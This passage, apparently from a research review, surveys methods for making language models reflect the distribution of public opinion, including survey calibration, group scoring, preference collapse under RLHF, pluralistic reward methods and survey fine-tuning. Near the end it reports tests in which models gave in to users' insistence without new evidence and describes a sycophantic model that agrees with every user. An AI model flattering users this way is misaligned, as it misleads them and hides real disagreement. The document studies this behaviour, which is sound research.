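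Survey data can correct a model's percentages without retraining the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used a regression to adjust the share a model gives each answer, bringing it closer to the human share. They fitted and tuned the regression on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Across three surveys and 15 models, the alignment score rose by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was much smaller for percentages the models wrote out, which were already more accurate. The average score for those percentages rose from 80.1 to 85.1 across the five main models.

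The table shows how this calibration affected some groups, using written percentages averaged over the five models.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Very liberal Americans | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched of 18 world regions fell from 16.6 points to 8.3. But the prompts did not name a region, so each model had a single distribution for all 18. Any change that moved this distribution closer to Central Africa's could move it away from Northern Europe's.

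Much of the improvement also came from the weakest model, OLMo-2 7B, whose score for Central Africa rose from 38.0 to 79.0. On the same survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score fell from 89.3 to 87.7. Kambhatla and colleagues had only four to six test examples for each group, so most of the group differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that fitting a separate correction for each group would probably work better, but did not test this.

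### Three ways to score groups

A developer can report a model's distance from each group, score the model by its worst-matched group, or average the distances with equal weight for each group. Suppose a population has three groups, and two models have the following distances from them.

| | 70% group | 25% group | 5% group | Population-weighted average | Equal-weighted average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
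| Model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.09** | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.15** | **0.15** |

Weighting groups by population favors model A, even though that model badly misrepresents the smallest group. Weighting groups equally, or scoring each model on the group it represents worst, favors model B. Reporting results for every group reveals the trade-off but leaves the developer to decide which model is better.

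The worst-group score works best when a model can answer separately for each group. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the population and 90% of its members say yes to a question, while 10% of everyone else says yes. A model that gives everyone the same distribution gets its best worst-group score by answering yes 50% of the time. That is 40 percentage points from each group and 36 points from the national figure of 86%. Training such a model on this score would let 5% of the population pull its answers far from national opinion.

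### Small samples

Sampling noise affects the worst-group score most, because small groups have high noise floors and the worst group is often just the smallest. A developer should therefore set a minimum group size in advance and report the expected noise beside each distance.

Weighting groups equally gives noisy groups as much influence as well-measured ones. Li and colleagues scored models by the chance that a simulated answer matches a random group member's answer. On abortion, an exact copy of the survey's distributions scored 0.44 with population weights and 0.70 with equal weights, partly because tiny groups look unanimous. GPT-4 beat the exact copy with population weights, scoring 0.49, but fell below it with equal weights, scoring 0.55. This score also favors models that always give the most common answer, so it is a poor test of distributions under either weighting.

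Reporting results for every group reveals the problem but does not solve it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested how well a simulator reproduced the relationships between people's traits and their answers. Agreement with the human data was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The paper describes the gap as only suggestive because the subgroup was small.

When a small group combines two traits, data on larger groups can help estimate its opinions. Suppose 50% of the population, 55% of women and 40% of rural people support a policy. If the effects of the two traits add up, support among rural women is 55% + 40% − 50% = 45%. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos applied this rule to real survey data, its estimates had an average total variation distance of 0.062 from the opinions of the actual two-trait groups, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini's simulations. They recommend multilevel regression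 and post-stratification, which relies on a similar idea, as the standard that simulated respondents should have to beat.

### Overlapping identities

A model can match every group on a list and still be wrong about people who belong to two of them. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women, and their support for a policy is 80%, 20%, 20% and 80%, respectively. Support is then 50% among men, women, younger people and older people. A model that always gives 50% matches all four broad groups but is off by 30 percentage points for each of the four subgroups.

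Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that in 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021, the opinions of groups defined by two traits were close to what adding the effects of each trait would predict. But the models they tested usually behaved as if they had been given only one of the traits.

To show this, the researchers first recorded the pattern of a model's errors for each single trait. If a model used both traits of a Black Republican, its errors for that combination should resemble the sum of the two patterns. For GPT-4o-mini, they looked more like one pattern alone than the sum in 78.4% of cases. The researchers estimate that this would happen 40.3% of the time if the model combined traits properly and 84.3% if it always dropped one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same rates.

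The models dropped race and religion too often, although these traits had the strongest effects on real opinion. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic or Jewish, and kept "White" too often. Testing race and party separately would not reveal this omission, so a developer needs to test at least the larger combinations of traits.

Equal weighting creates another problem when groups overlap. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used 31 single-trait groups, including six racial groups and two genders. In an equal-weighted average of all 31, race would count three times as much as gender, only because it has more categories. A developer can avoid this by averaging within each trait first, though someone still has to decide how much each trait should count.

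### Deciding which groups to list

The worst-group score depends heavily on which groups are listed. Adding a group can never improve the score, and removing the worst-matched group usually does. A developer could therefore make a model look fairer by leaving out the people it represents worst. To prevent this, the developer should publish the list of groups and the minimum group size before testing the model.

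The list should also include traits that hardly affect people's answers. An evaluator who tests only groups known to disagree may accept a large simulated gap as reasonable. The invented political divide over banks is obvious only because real Americans with different politics mostly agree on that question.

Survey data can help identify groups that people might overlook. A developer could search half of the respondents for combinations of traits associated with unusual opinions, then test the model on the other half so that chance patterns in the first half do not affect the score. But this works only for traits that the survey recorded and groups with enough respondents in both halves.

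Wang and colleagues warn that prompting a model with demographic identities can make differences between groups seem fixed and innate. They found that other prompts, such as random personal details, produced at least as much variety in responses as demographic labels did. Those prompts can replace the labels when variety is the only goal, but checking whether a model misrepresents Black or Jewish people requires comparing its answers with the answers those people give.

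## How training pulls answers toward the majority, and methods that aim at the distribution

Most developers adjust a language model to people's preferences after it has learned to predict text. Even if every step works as intended, the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can produce a model that nearly always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer.

### From a 60/40 split to a lopsided model

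Raters first compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward, which is a score for each response. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, relates rewards to choices:

share preferring A to B = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the ratio of the exponentials of their rewards is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, so A's reward is higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. At this stage, the gap between the rewards still reflects the size of the majority.

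The developer then adjusts the model to earn a high average reward. If that is the only goal, the model does best by always answering A, because any mixture of A and B earns less. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this holds even if only 51% of raters prefer A.

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward:

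objective = average reward − β × Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model

Here β is the strength of the penalty. For each response, the slope of the objective is its reward minus β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability), minus a constant. At the optimum, this slope is the same for every response, which gives a formula that Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, treat as the foundation of several newer training methods:

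new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

For two responses, this simplifies to:

new odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1 ÷ β)

The table applies the formula when 60% of raters prefer A.

| Starting model (A/B) | β | New odds | Trained model (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60/40 |
| 80/20 | 1 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86/14 |
| 20/80 | 1 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27/73 |
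| 50/50 | 0.1 | 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 | 98/2 |
| 80/20 | 0.1 | 4 × 1.5¹⁰ = 231 | 99.6/0.4 |

The trained model matches the raters only in the first row. With β at 1, it combines the raters' preference with the starting model's. With β at 0.1, it raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which has the same effect as sampling from their response distribution at a temperature of 0.1.

Tuning β does not solve the problem. A model that starts at 80/20 ends above 80% for any β, because training always moves it toward the response with the higher reward. A model that starts at 20/80 would reach 60/40 with a β of about 0.23, but a different question would need a different value.

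Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can occur even when the reward is accurate. In their experiment with Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave nearly all of the probability to one of two random responses to the same prompt. If the starting model gives 1% to a response that 60% of raters prefer, training with β at 1 raises this to only 1.5%. Length may be part of the reason for the imbalance. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long response is usually much less likely than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses.

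The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but real models can lose variety earlier. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) follows Tulu, an openly documented model, through its training and compares its answers with the World Values Survey. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, removed half the spread in its answers, and the preference training that followed restored a little. A model's narrow range of opinions therefore does not always come from preference training.

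The reward may also misrepresent the public. Yang measured the opinions implied by seven open reward models and found that they tended to favor the same demographic groups, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of groups on OpinionQA. Prompting a reward model to take a particular group's perspective did not remove the bias.

Comparisons also don't record whether a rater would have accepted the losing response. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged which responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would discard responses that most people found acceptable. The study is small, but the problem applies to any method that learns only from which response won.

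### Preference matching

The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy: optimizing a single reward less aggressively, making the reward richer, and training several rewards. Xiao and colleagues keep the single reward and look for a different penalty that would make the trained model match the raters.

Let π be the probability of a response, r its reward and R(π) the unknown replacement. The objective is the sum of π × (r + R(π)) over all responses. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) is the same for every response. Matching the raters requires π to be proportional to e^r, so r must equal ln π plus a constant. Substituting this for r gives:

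R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives R(π) = −ln π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −ln π over a model's responses is its entropy, which is higher when the responses are more varied. The developer therefore adds the entropy to the average reward with a weight of 1.

In the 60/40 example, suppose A's reward is 0.41 and B's is 0. A model that always answers A scores 0.41 on this objective, one that splits its answers 86/14 scores 0.76, and one that splits them 60/40 scores 0.92, the maximum. The starting model does not appear in the objective, so it has no effect on the optimum.

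The method failed badly when applied directly to text with one small model, OPT-1.3B, which produced unnatural sentences with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each word is. An entropy bonus encourages the model to spread probability over all strings of words, and vastly more of these are meaningless than meaningful. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses to which the starting model assigns enough probability, and use the ordinary penalty for the rest.

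At the most favorable value of β for each model, the modified method reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's relative preference for two responses and the preference implied by the reward from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Across the three values tested, the best reductions ranged from 13% to 30% for Llama and from 19% to 41% for OPT. In Llama's most favorable case, responses also became more than twice as long, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to encourage variety.

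Even a model that matched the reward perfectly might not match public opinion, because the method assigns probabilities to texts rather than to opinions. Suppose 60% of people hold one view, which can be worded in one way, and 40% hold another, which can be worded in three ways. Suppose also that people prefer the majority's wording to each of the other three by 60 to 40. The model then gives the four responses probabilities in the ratio 1.5 : 1 : 1 : 1, so it expresses the majority view only a third of the time.

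### Several rewards whose votes match the raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a set of rewards whose weights sum to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the rewards that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For a single question on which raters split 60/40, two rewards that favor opposite responses are enough, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

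The developer trains a separate model on each reward and, for each request, picks one at random according to the weights. The tendency to collapse is then useful, because if each model always gives the answer its own reward prefers, 60% of replies are A and 40% are B.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1 ÷ ε. This is because a set of rewards that copied the preferences of k randomly chosen people would have the same sampling error as a poll of k people, and the expected square of that error shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ k. The typical error would be at most 10 percentage points with 25 rewards and 5 with 100. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

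The practical method adds one reward at a time. The developer trains each new reward on the errors the existing set still makes, then recalculates all the weights. The training data must include the share of raters who chose each response, but many datasets record only the majority label.

The researchers trained sets of up to eight rewards on four datasets. Sets of two to four already had lower error than the best possible single reward, which always predicts the majority's choice. But a single reward is easy to beat when raters are divided. If a share p of raters agree with the majority, the best single reward has a squared error of (1 − p)². An uninformative set, made of any reward and its exact opposite with equal weights, predicts 50% for everything and has a squared error of (p − 0.5)². This set has the lower average error whenever the mean of p is below 75%. The mean was 63% in one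 dataset and 74% in another, so beating a single reward on these two is weak evidence that a set has learned how opinion divides. The results on the other two datasets are more convincing because their means were 76% and 84%.

When there are three or more options, matching how people split on each pair also does not guarantee matching the distribution of their first choices. Suppose a town is deciding whether to keep, shrink or close its hospital. Half of the residents rank the options in that order, and the other half rank them in reverse, so the town splits 50/50 on every pair. In a second town, all six possible rankings are equally common, so it also splits 50/50 on every pair. Yet nobody in the first town ranks "shrink" first, while a third of the second town does. Rewards calibrated to one town's pairwise choices are also calibrated to the other's.

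Raheja and Pochhi note that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) adds that representing many people's preferences with a few rewards always loses information, so developers need to define which losses are acceptable. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove rewards that conflict unusually often with the public's preferences, with a limited loss of calibration. This may keep out extreme views, but it could also exclude a small minority that the developer wanted to represent.

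### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim directly at the share of people who rank each response first. Because pairwise comparisons do not reveal these shares, they calculate the largest share that the comparisons allow. If 70% of people prefer another response to A, at most 30% can rank A first. The upper limit u for a response is therefore the lowest share of support it receives against any other response. The model then answers in proportion to these limits:

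probability of a response = its u ÷ the sum of u over all responses

With two responses, the limits are the real shares, so if the public splits 60/40, the model's answers do too. In both hospital towns, every limit is 50%, so the model gives each option a third of the time. This exactly matches opinion in the second town. In the first, "keep" and "close" each get a third of the answers instead of half, and "shrink" gets a third although it is nobody's first choice.

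The method satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never makes the model less likely to give it.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the model favors it too.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the model gives each group's first choice at least some fraction α of the time that the group's size would justify. An α of 1 is a perfect match.
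- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can gain only limited influence. In the worst case, a group with a share w of the population can raise its first choice to (1 + w) ÷ 2 of the answers.

The guarantee against manipulation is weak for small groups. A group making up 10% of people could still obtain up to 55% of the answers for its choice. Kim and colleagues also derive a tighter bound that depends on how many people could rank that choice first. If at most 30% could, the group could raise its choice to no more than 25% of the answers.

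No method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2 ÷ M for every public, where M is the number of responses. When all pairs are tied, the method must give some response at most 1 ÷ M of the answers. All pairs would be tied if half of the public ranked that response first and the other half had exactly the opposite rankings. The response's proper frequency would then be one half, so it would get at most 2 ÷ M of its proper frequency. With 20 responses, this limit is 0.1.

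Real publics are often easier to represent than this worst case. Kim and colleagues' proportional method achieved an α of 0.49 on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Standard preference training had an α of 0 because it never chose some people's favorite movie. However, its choices won 78% of comparisons against a randomly chosen movie, while the proportional method's won 60%. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, a developer cannot always give that option and also represent the people who prefer something else. Kim and colleagues provide a setting for moving gradually between these two goals.

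The gains were less clear for language models. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-3B on simulated preferences among ten colors, α was only 0.09, compared with approximately 0 for direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that doesn't use a separate reward. In two tests with more ordinary prompts, α was 0.14, compared with 0.13 for DPO, when responses differed in level of expertise, and 0.50, compared with 0.38, when they differed in style. GPT-4.1 classified the responses in these two tests, which added noise.

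### Max-min training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from a different problem, which is that a single reward averages the groups' preferences, weighted by population, before training begins. They prove a lower limit on how poorly the resulting model serves a group, and this limit rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

Their alternative gives each group its own reward and trains the model to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It doesn't require group labels, because the algorithm assigns each person to the reward that best explains their choices, refits the rewards and repeats. At each training step, it finds the group the model serves worst and improves the model for that group.

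In a test with two simulated groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times as large. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Training | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
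| One reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, majority ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Max-min training helped the minority with no apparent harm to the majority. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Results were similar for two other pairs of groups.

The groups' wishes may also have been fairly compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But on a yes/no question, making one answer more likely makes the other less likely. If each group gets a reward of 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other, max-min training without the penalty produces the same 50/50 split as the worst-group score, however small the minority is.

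The result also depends on how the developer scales the rewards. Bradley-Terry fits only the differences between rewards, so adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of the group's predicted choices. But the minority's average reward is then never below 1, so the majority always counts as the worst-served group, and the optimum is to give the majority's answer every time. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale, for instance by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model. *MPO* (2025) objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

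### Fine-tuning on survey distributions

When a survey gives the response distribution, a developer can train the model on it directly, without using rewards. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this called SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 response distributions, each for one question and one of 22 American groups. The prompt names the group, and training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the group's real distribution to the model's next-word probabilities. This is equivalent to using log loss, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the group's real distribution.

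The table shows average Wasserstein distances on OpinionQA questions, whose surveys the researchers left out of training.

| Source of answers | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answer | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 39% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one, though both remained about three times as far from the public as another human sample was. The gains were similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

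Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on text from different communities. It reduced errors in predicting the most common answer from 73% to 56%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than that of a uniform distribution. Improving a model's prediction of the most common answer can therefore make its distribution worse.

The improvement went beyond a general move toward average American opinion. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* tests this by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the answers with another group's. When the groups differed in education, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to those of groups with similar education, as real people's are, but the original model's were not. For age groups missing from the training data, fine-tuning still closed about 45% of the gap between the original model and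 a human sample, almost the same as for groups in the data. More data should help, but with diminishing returns, since a random quarter of the dataset produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement.

Jo fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, on OpinionQA. On unseen questions, fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Raising the temperature to a single best value for all questions achieved 0.17, so flattening the model's answers was enough to get more than half of the improvement. Choosing the best temperature for each question achieved 0.11, but this requires already knowing the public's answers.

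Training on one topic usually improved results on other topics too. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. But the model's scores fell on nearly all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suggests that training on answer letters for opinion questions interfered with the model's choice of letters on factual questions.

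Jo also asked both versions open questions, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference between their replies. This is reassuring about side effects, but it also means matching the public's multiple-choice answers did not noticeably change the opinions the model expressed in conversation.

Training on written answers had broader effects. Jo fine-tuned the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. This reduced the total variation distance on unseen questions from about 0.74 to 0.67 and improved the MMLU results. But the model also began to end jokes before the punchline and cut off about a third of its short stories. The training answers were only a few words long, and the model had apparently learned to stop early.

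Fine-tuning on survey data can also make a model's answers less varied even as it brings their distribution closer to the human one. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* trained models to answer the World Values Survey as particular personas. Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, and the Wasserstein distance fell in every case, from 0.69 to 0.55 for Tulu. But the spread of answers shrank as the models moved toward the most common answer for each persona.

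### Which target each method reaches

The table shows each method's ideal result on a question that splits the public 60/40, when the starting model's answers split 80/20. The max-min row assumes equally scaled rewards and no penalty.

| Method | Target | Share giving the majority's answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, β = 0.1 | Majority | 99.6% | Pairwise choices |
| One reward, β = 1 | Neither majority nor shares | 86% | Pairwise choices |
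| Preference matching | Shares implied by the reward | 60% | Pairwise choices |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Population shares on each pair | 60% | Several raters per pair |
| Population-proportional alignment | Shares of first choices | 60% | Pairwise choices |
| Max-min training | Group floor | 50% | Several choices per person |
| Survey fine-tuning | Population or group shares | 60% | Response distributions |

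Four methods agree on 60% because the question has only two answers. With more answers, they can differ. In the first hospital town, where nobody ranks "shrink" first, preference matching and population-proportional alignment would both give that answer a third of the time. With pairwise calibrated rewards, the share could be anywhere from zero to a third or more, depending on which calibrated set the training found. The developer could learn that the right figure is zero only from a survey that asked for people's first choice.

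*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers had not applied pluralistic methods, or methods from social choice theory, to widely available models. Even if a developer adopts one, later training can undo its effect. Suppose survey fine-tuning produces a model that matches a 60/40 public exactly, and the developer then runs ordinary preference training with raters who are also split 60/40. The majority answer's share rises to 69% when β is 1 and to 99% when β is 0.1. A match measured before the final stage of training is therefore weak evidence of how well the released model will match the public.

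## Should a model answer in proportion to public opinion?

Training a model to match a distribution makes sense only if the model should give an opinion held by 70% of the population 70% of the time, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the idea. The case for building such a model has four premises:

1. A widely used model should reflect the people it serves.
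2. Reflecting people means matching the proportions in which they hold each view.
3. Surveys measure the relevant opinions.
4. Sampling answers in those proportions delivers the match to users.

In support of the first premise, Sorensen and colleagues argue that human diversity is valuable in itself, and that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. A widely used model could also change public opinion. Suppose 70% of users favor a policy, and in each round of conversations one user in ten adopts whatever view the model expresses. If the model always expresses the majority view, support rises to 73% after one round and to about 90% after ten. If it expresses the two views in a 70/30 ratio, support stays at 70% on average, because equal numbers of people switch in each direction.

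This is a good reason to prefer proportional answers to majority answers, but a model that took no side would leave support at 70% too. A model can also reflect its users without copying their proportions. For example, a public library serves a town by stocking books from many viewpoints, and few people expect the mix of books to match the town's votes in the last election.

### Agreement with a random person

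On a yes/no question that divides the public 70/30, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that samples its answers in proportion to public opinion agrees 58% of the time, because it and the person both give the majority answer 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both give the minority answer 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the majority's share is p, sampling lowers agreement by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The loss is zero when the public is evenly split or unanimous, and reaches its maximum of 12.5 points at a 75/25 split.

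*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) uses the same calculation to describe a common mistake in prediction. In the experiment, people saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red one, and guessed which cup in each pair hid a dollar coin. They knew that a die with seven green faces and three red ones had determined each hiding place. Always guessing green wins $7 on average, but many people guessed green seven times and red three times, which wins $5.80 on average. When the researchers described both strategies, over 40% of those who had guessed this way said that always guessing green was better.

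The comparison counts against proportional answers only if a model's answer is a guess about what the user thinks. Distributional pluralism has a different goal that requires some minority answers. Always giving the most popular answer also leaves out many people. Wu and colleagues found that in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no option had more than 60% support, so the most popular answer would not match the views of at least 40% of people.

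### Lotteries and fairness to minorities

Sampling distributes agreement more evenly. If opinion is split 70/30, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority. A model that samples agrees with people in the majority 70% of the time and people in the minority 30%.

Amar (1984) proposed choosing legislators by a similar method, which he called lottery voting. Officials would draw one ballot at random, and the candidate named on it would win, so a candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, considers the same procedure for group decisions. Suppose five people disagree with three others on each of eight decisions. Under majority rule, the five would win every decision, so counting each person separately, people would get their way 40 times.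 If the larger group won five decisions and the smaller group three, the total would fall to 34, but everyone would sometimes get their way. A lottery produces roughly this division over many decisions, though it does not guarantee it.

A lottery also gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose four people answer 2 on a five-point scale and a fifth wants the result to be 3. If a model adopts the mean, an honest 3 produces 2.2, but a false 5 produces 2.6, which is closer to what the fifth person wants. If the model copies one person chosen at random, the fifth person's answer matters only if they are chosen, and a lie would then give them a result they don't want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a lottery removes the incentive to exaggerate for AI systems when each person's preferences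 are a weighted sum of the features of the possible responses.

However, these arguments concern decisions that apply to everybody, and a chatbot's opinion doesn't bind anyone. A minority that wins a lottery vote gets the policy it wanted, but when a model samples the minority's view, only one user hears it, and 70% of the time that user belongs to the majority.

Suppose the public splits 70% to 30% on a question and a model gives each view in that proportion. In 1,000 conversations with different users, 90 of the 300 people in the minority would hear their own view and 210 would hear the majority's. All 1,000 users would hear only one view, without learning how many people share it. Even someone who asked the question in five separate conversations would have a 16% chance of hearing the minority view more often than the majority view. The model would be fair to the two groups in that each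 view gets its share of the replies, but individual users would learn very little about the disagreement.

### Facts, inequality and changing opinions

Surveys measure what people believe, including their mistakes. If 30% of the public thinks that antibiotics kill viruses, a model that answers in proportion will give that wrong answer to about 300 of every 1,000 users who ask. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept it. Proportional answers are hard to defend when a question has a correct answer.

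The majority is sometimes a better guide to facts than a random person. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A model with access to good evidence should use it in both cases.

Many questions mix facts and values. Whether to ban a pesticide depends on how harmful it is and on how much risk people will accept for cheaper food. A poll counts two supporters of a ban the same way even if one has a false belief about the harm and the other knows the facts but is more cautious. A model can state the evidence on harm and then describe how people weigh the risk, but the poll's overall percentages don't separate people's factual beliefs from their values.

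Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the problem of common but harmful opinions by allowing only reasonable answers. If opinion divides 60/30/10 and a developer excludes the 10% view, the other two would appear 67% and 33% of the time. This may be sensible, but the answers no longer match public opinion, and they depend partly on the developer's judgment of what is reasonable.

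Even on questions of value, matching the public's proportions may be the wrong goal. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) point out that structural inequality often shapes the distribution of opinion, so copying it can reproduce existing exclusions. Suppose 90% of a city's residents consider the bus service adequate, and most of the other 10% are people without cars. A model that matches these proportions would call the service adequate in 90% of its replies, mostly repeating the views of people who rarely take the bus. Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting perspectives by expertise and equity as well as prevalence, and showing users where they came from.

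Opinions also change after a survey ends. If support for a policy rises by two points a year, a model that matched the public three years ago is now six points off. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) warns of value lock-in, in which a model keeps the values that prevailed when it was trained. It proposes periodically asking new participants a small, carefully chosen subset of the original questions and updating how the system combines preferences, without retraining the whole model.

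No survey covers most of what users ask. Sorensen and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether any data exist on how often people would give each response to an open-ended question. A pollster can ask whether the government should spend more on elderly care, but probably has no figures on how the public would advise a particular person whose father refuses to stop driving.

### The same totals with different conversations

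A model can also match the distribution of opinion across all users while telling each of them whatever they already believe. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) make this objection to distributional pluralism in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. Suppose 700 users hold the majority view, 300 hold the minority view, and all of them state their opinion before asking for the model's. The table compares a sycophantic model, which agrees with every user, with one that samples its answers in proportion to public opinion.

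| Model | Majority users who hear the majority view | Majority users who hear the minority view | Minority users who hear the majority view | Minority users who hear the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion | 490 | 210 | 210 | 90 |
| Agrees with every user | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Both models express the majority view 700 times and the minority view 300 times, so both have a total variation distance of zero from the public. But the sycophantic model never exposes anyone to disagreement.

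Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how readily models give in to users. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim about a subject such as health, money or politics, gets a reply, and then insists on the claim without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. When Claude changed its position, annotators judged that it had done so for a good reason only 18% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-4o.

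These percentages probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The test deliberately put pressure on the models, and a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving toward the user was not always a mistake. The users also gave no new arguments, so the models had little good reason to change position. The experiment shows that models adapt to individual users, but it did not measure whether this makes their answers match the public's.

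*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports a related effect without the pressure. Its benchmark measures how many of a crowd's claims appear in a model's open-ended response. Models covered fewer of these claims when told a user's belief.

A developer can detect sycophancy by measuring the response distribution separately for users who have stated different views. In the example, the sampling model gives both groups the majority answer 70% of the time, while the sycophantic model always gives it to one group and never to the other. But passing this test wouldn't make the sampled answers useful to the people who receive them. Wu and Bodhwani note that matching a population doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

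### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal. In an invented poll, 35% say never, 25% say only for the terminally ill, and 40% say for anyone with an incurable condition that causes great suffering. The table compares five kinds of reply. Distance is the number of steps between the model's answer and the user's view, with the options in the order given.

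| Reply | Users who hear their own view | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer (any incurable condition) | 40% | 0.95 |
| Median answer (terminal illness only) | 25% | 0.75 |
| One answer sampled in proportion | 34.5% | 0.94 |
| Summary of all three views | 100% | no single answer |
| All three views with their shares | 100% | no single answer |

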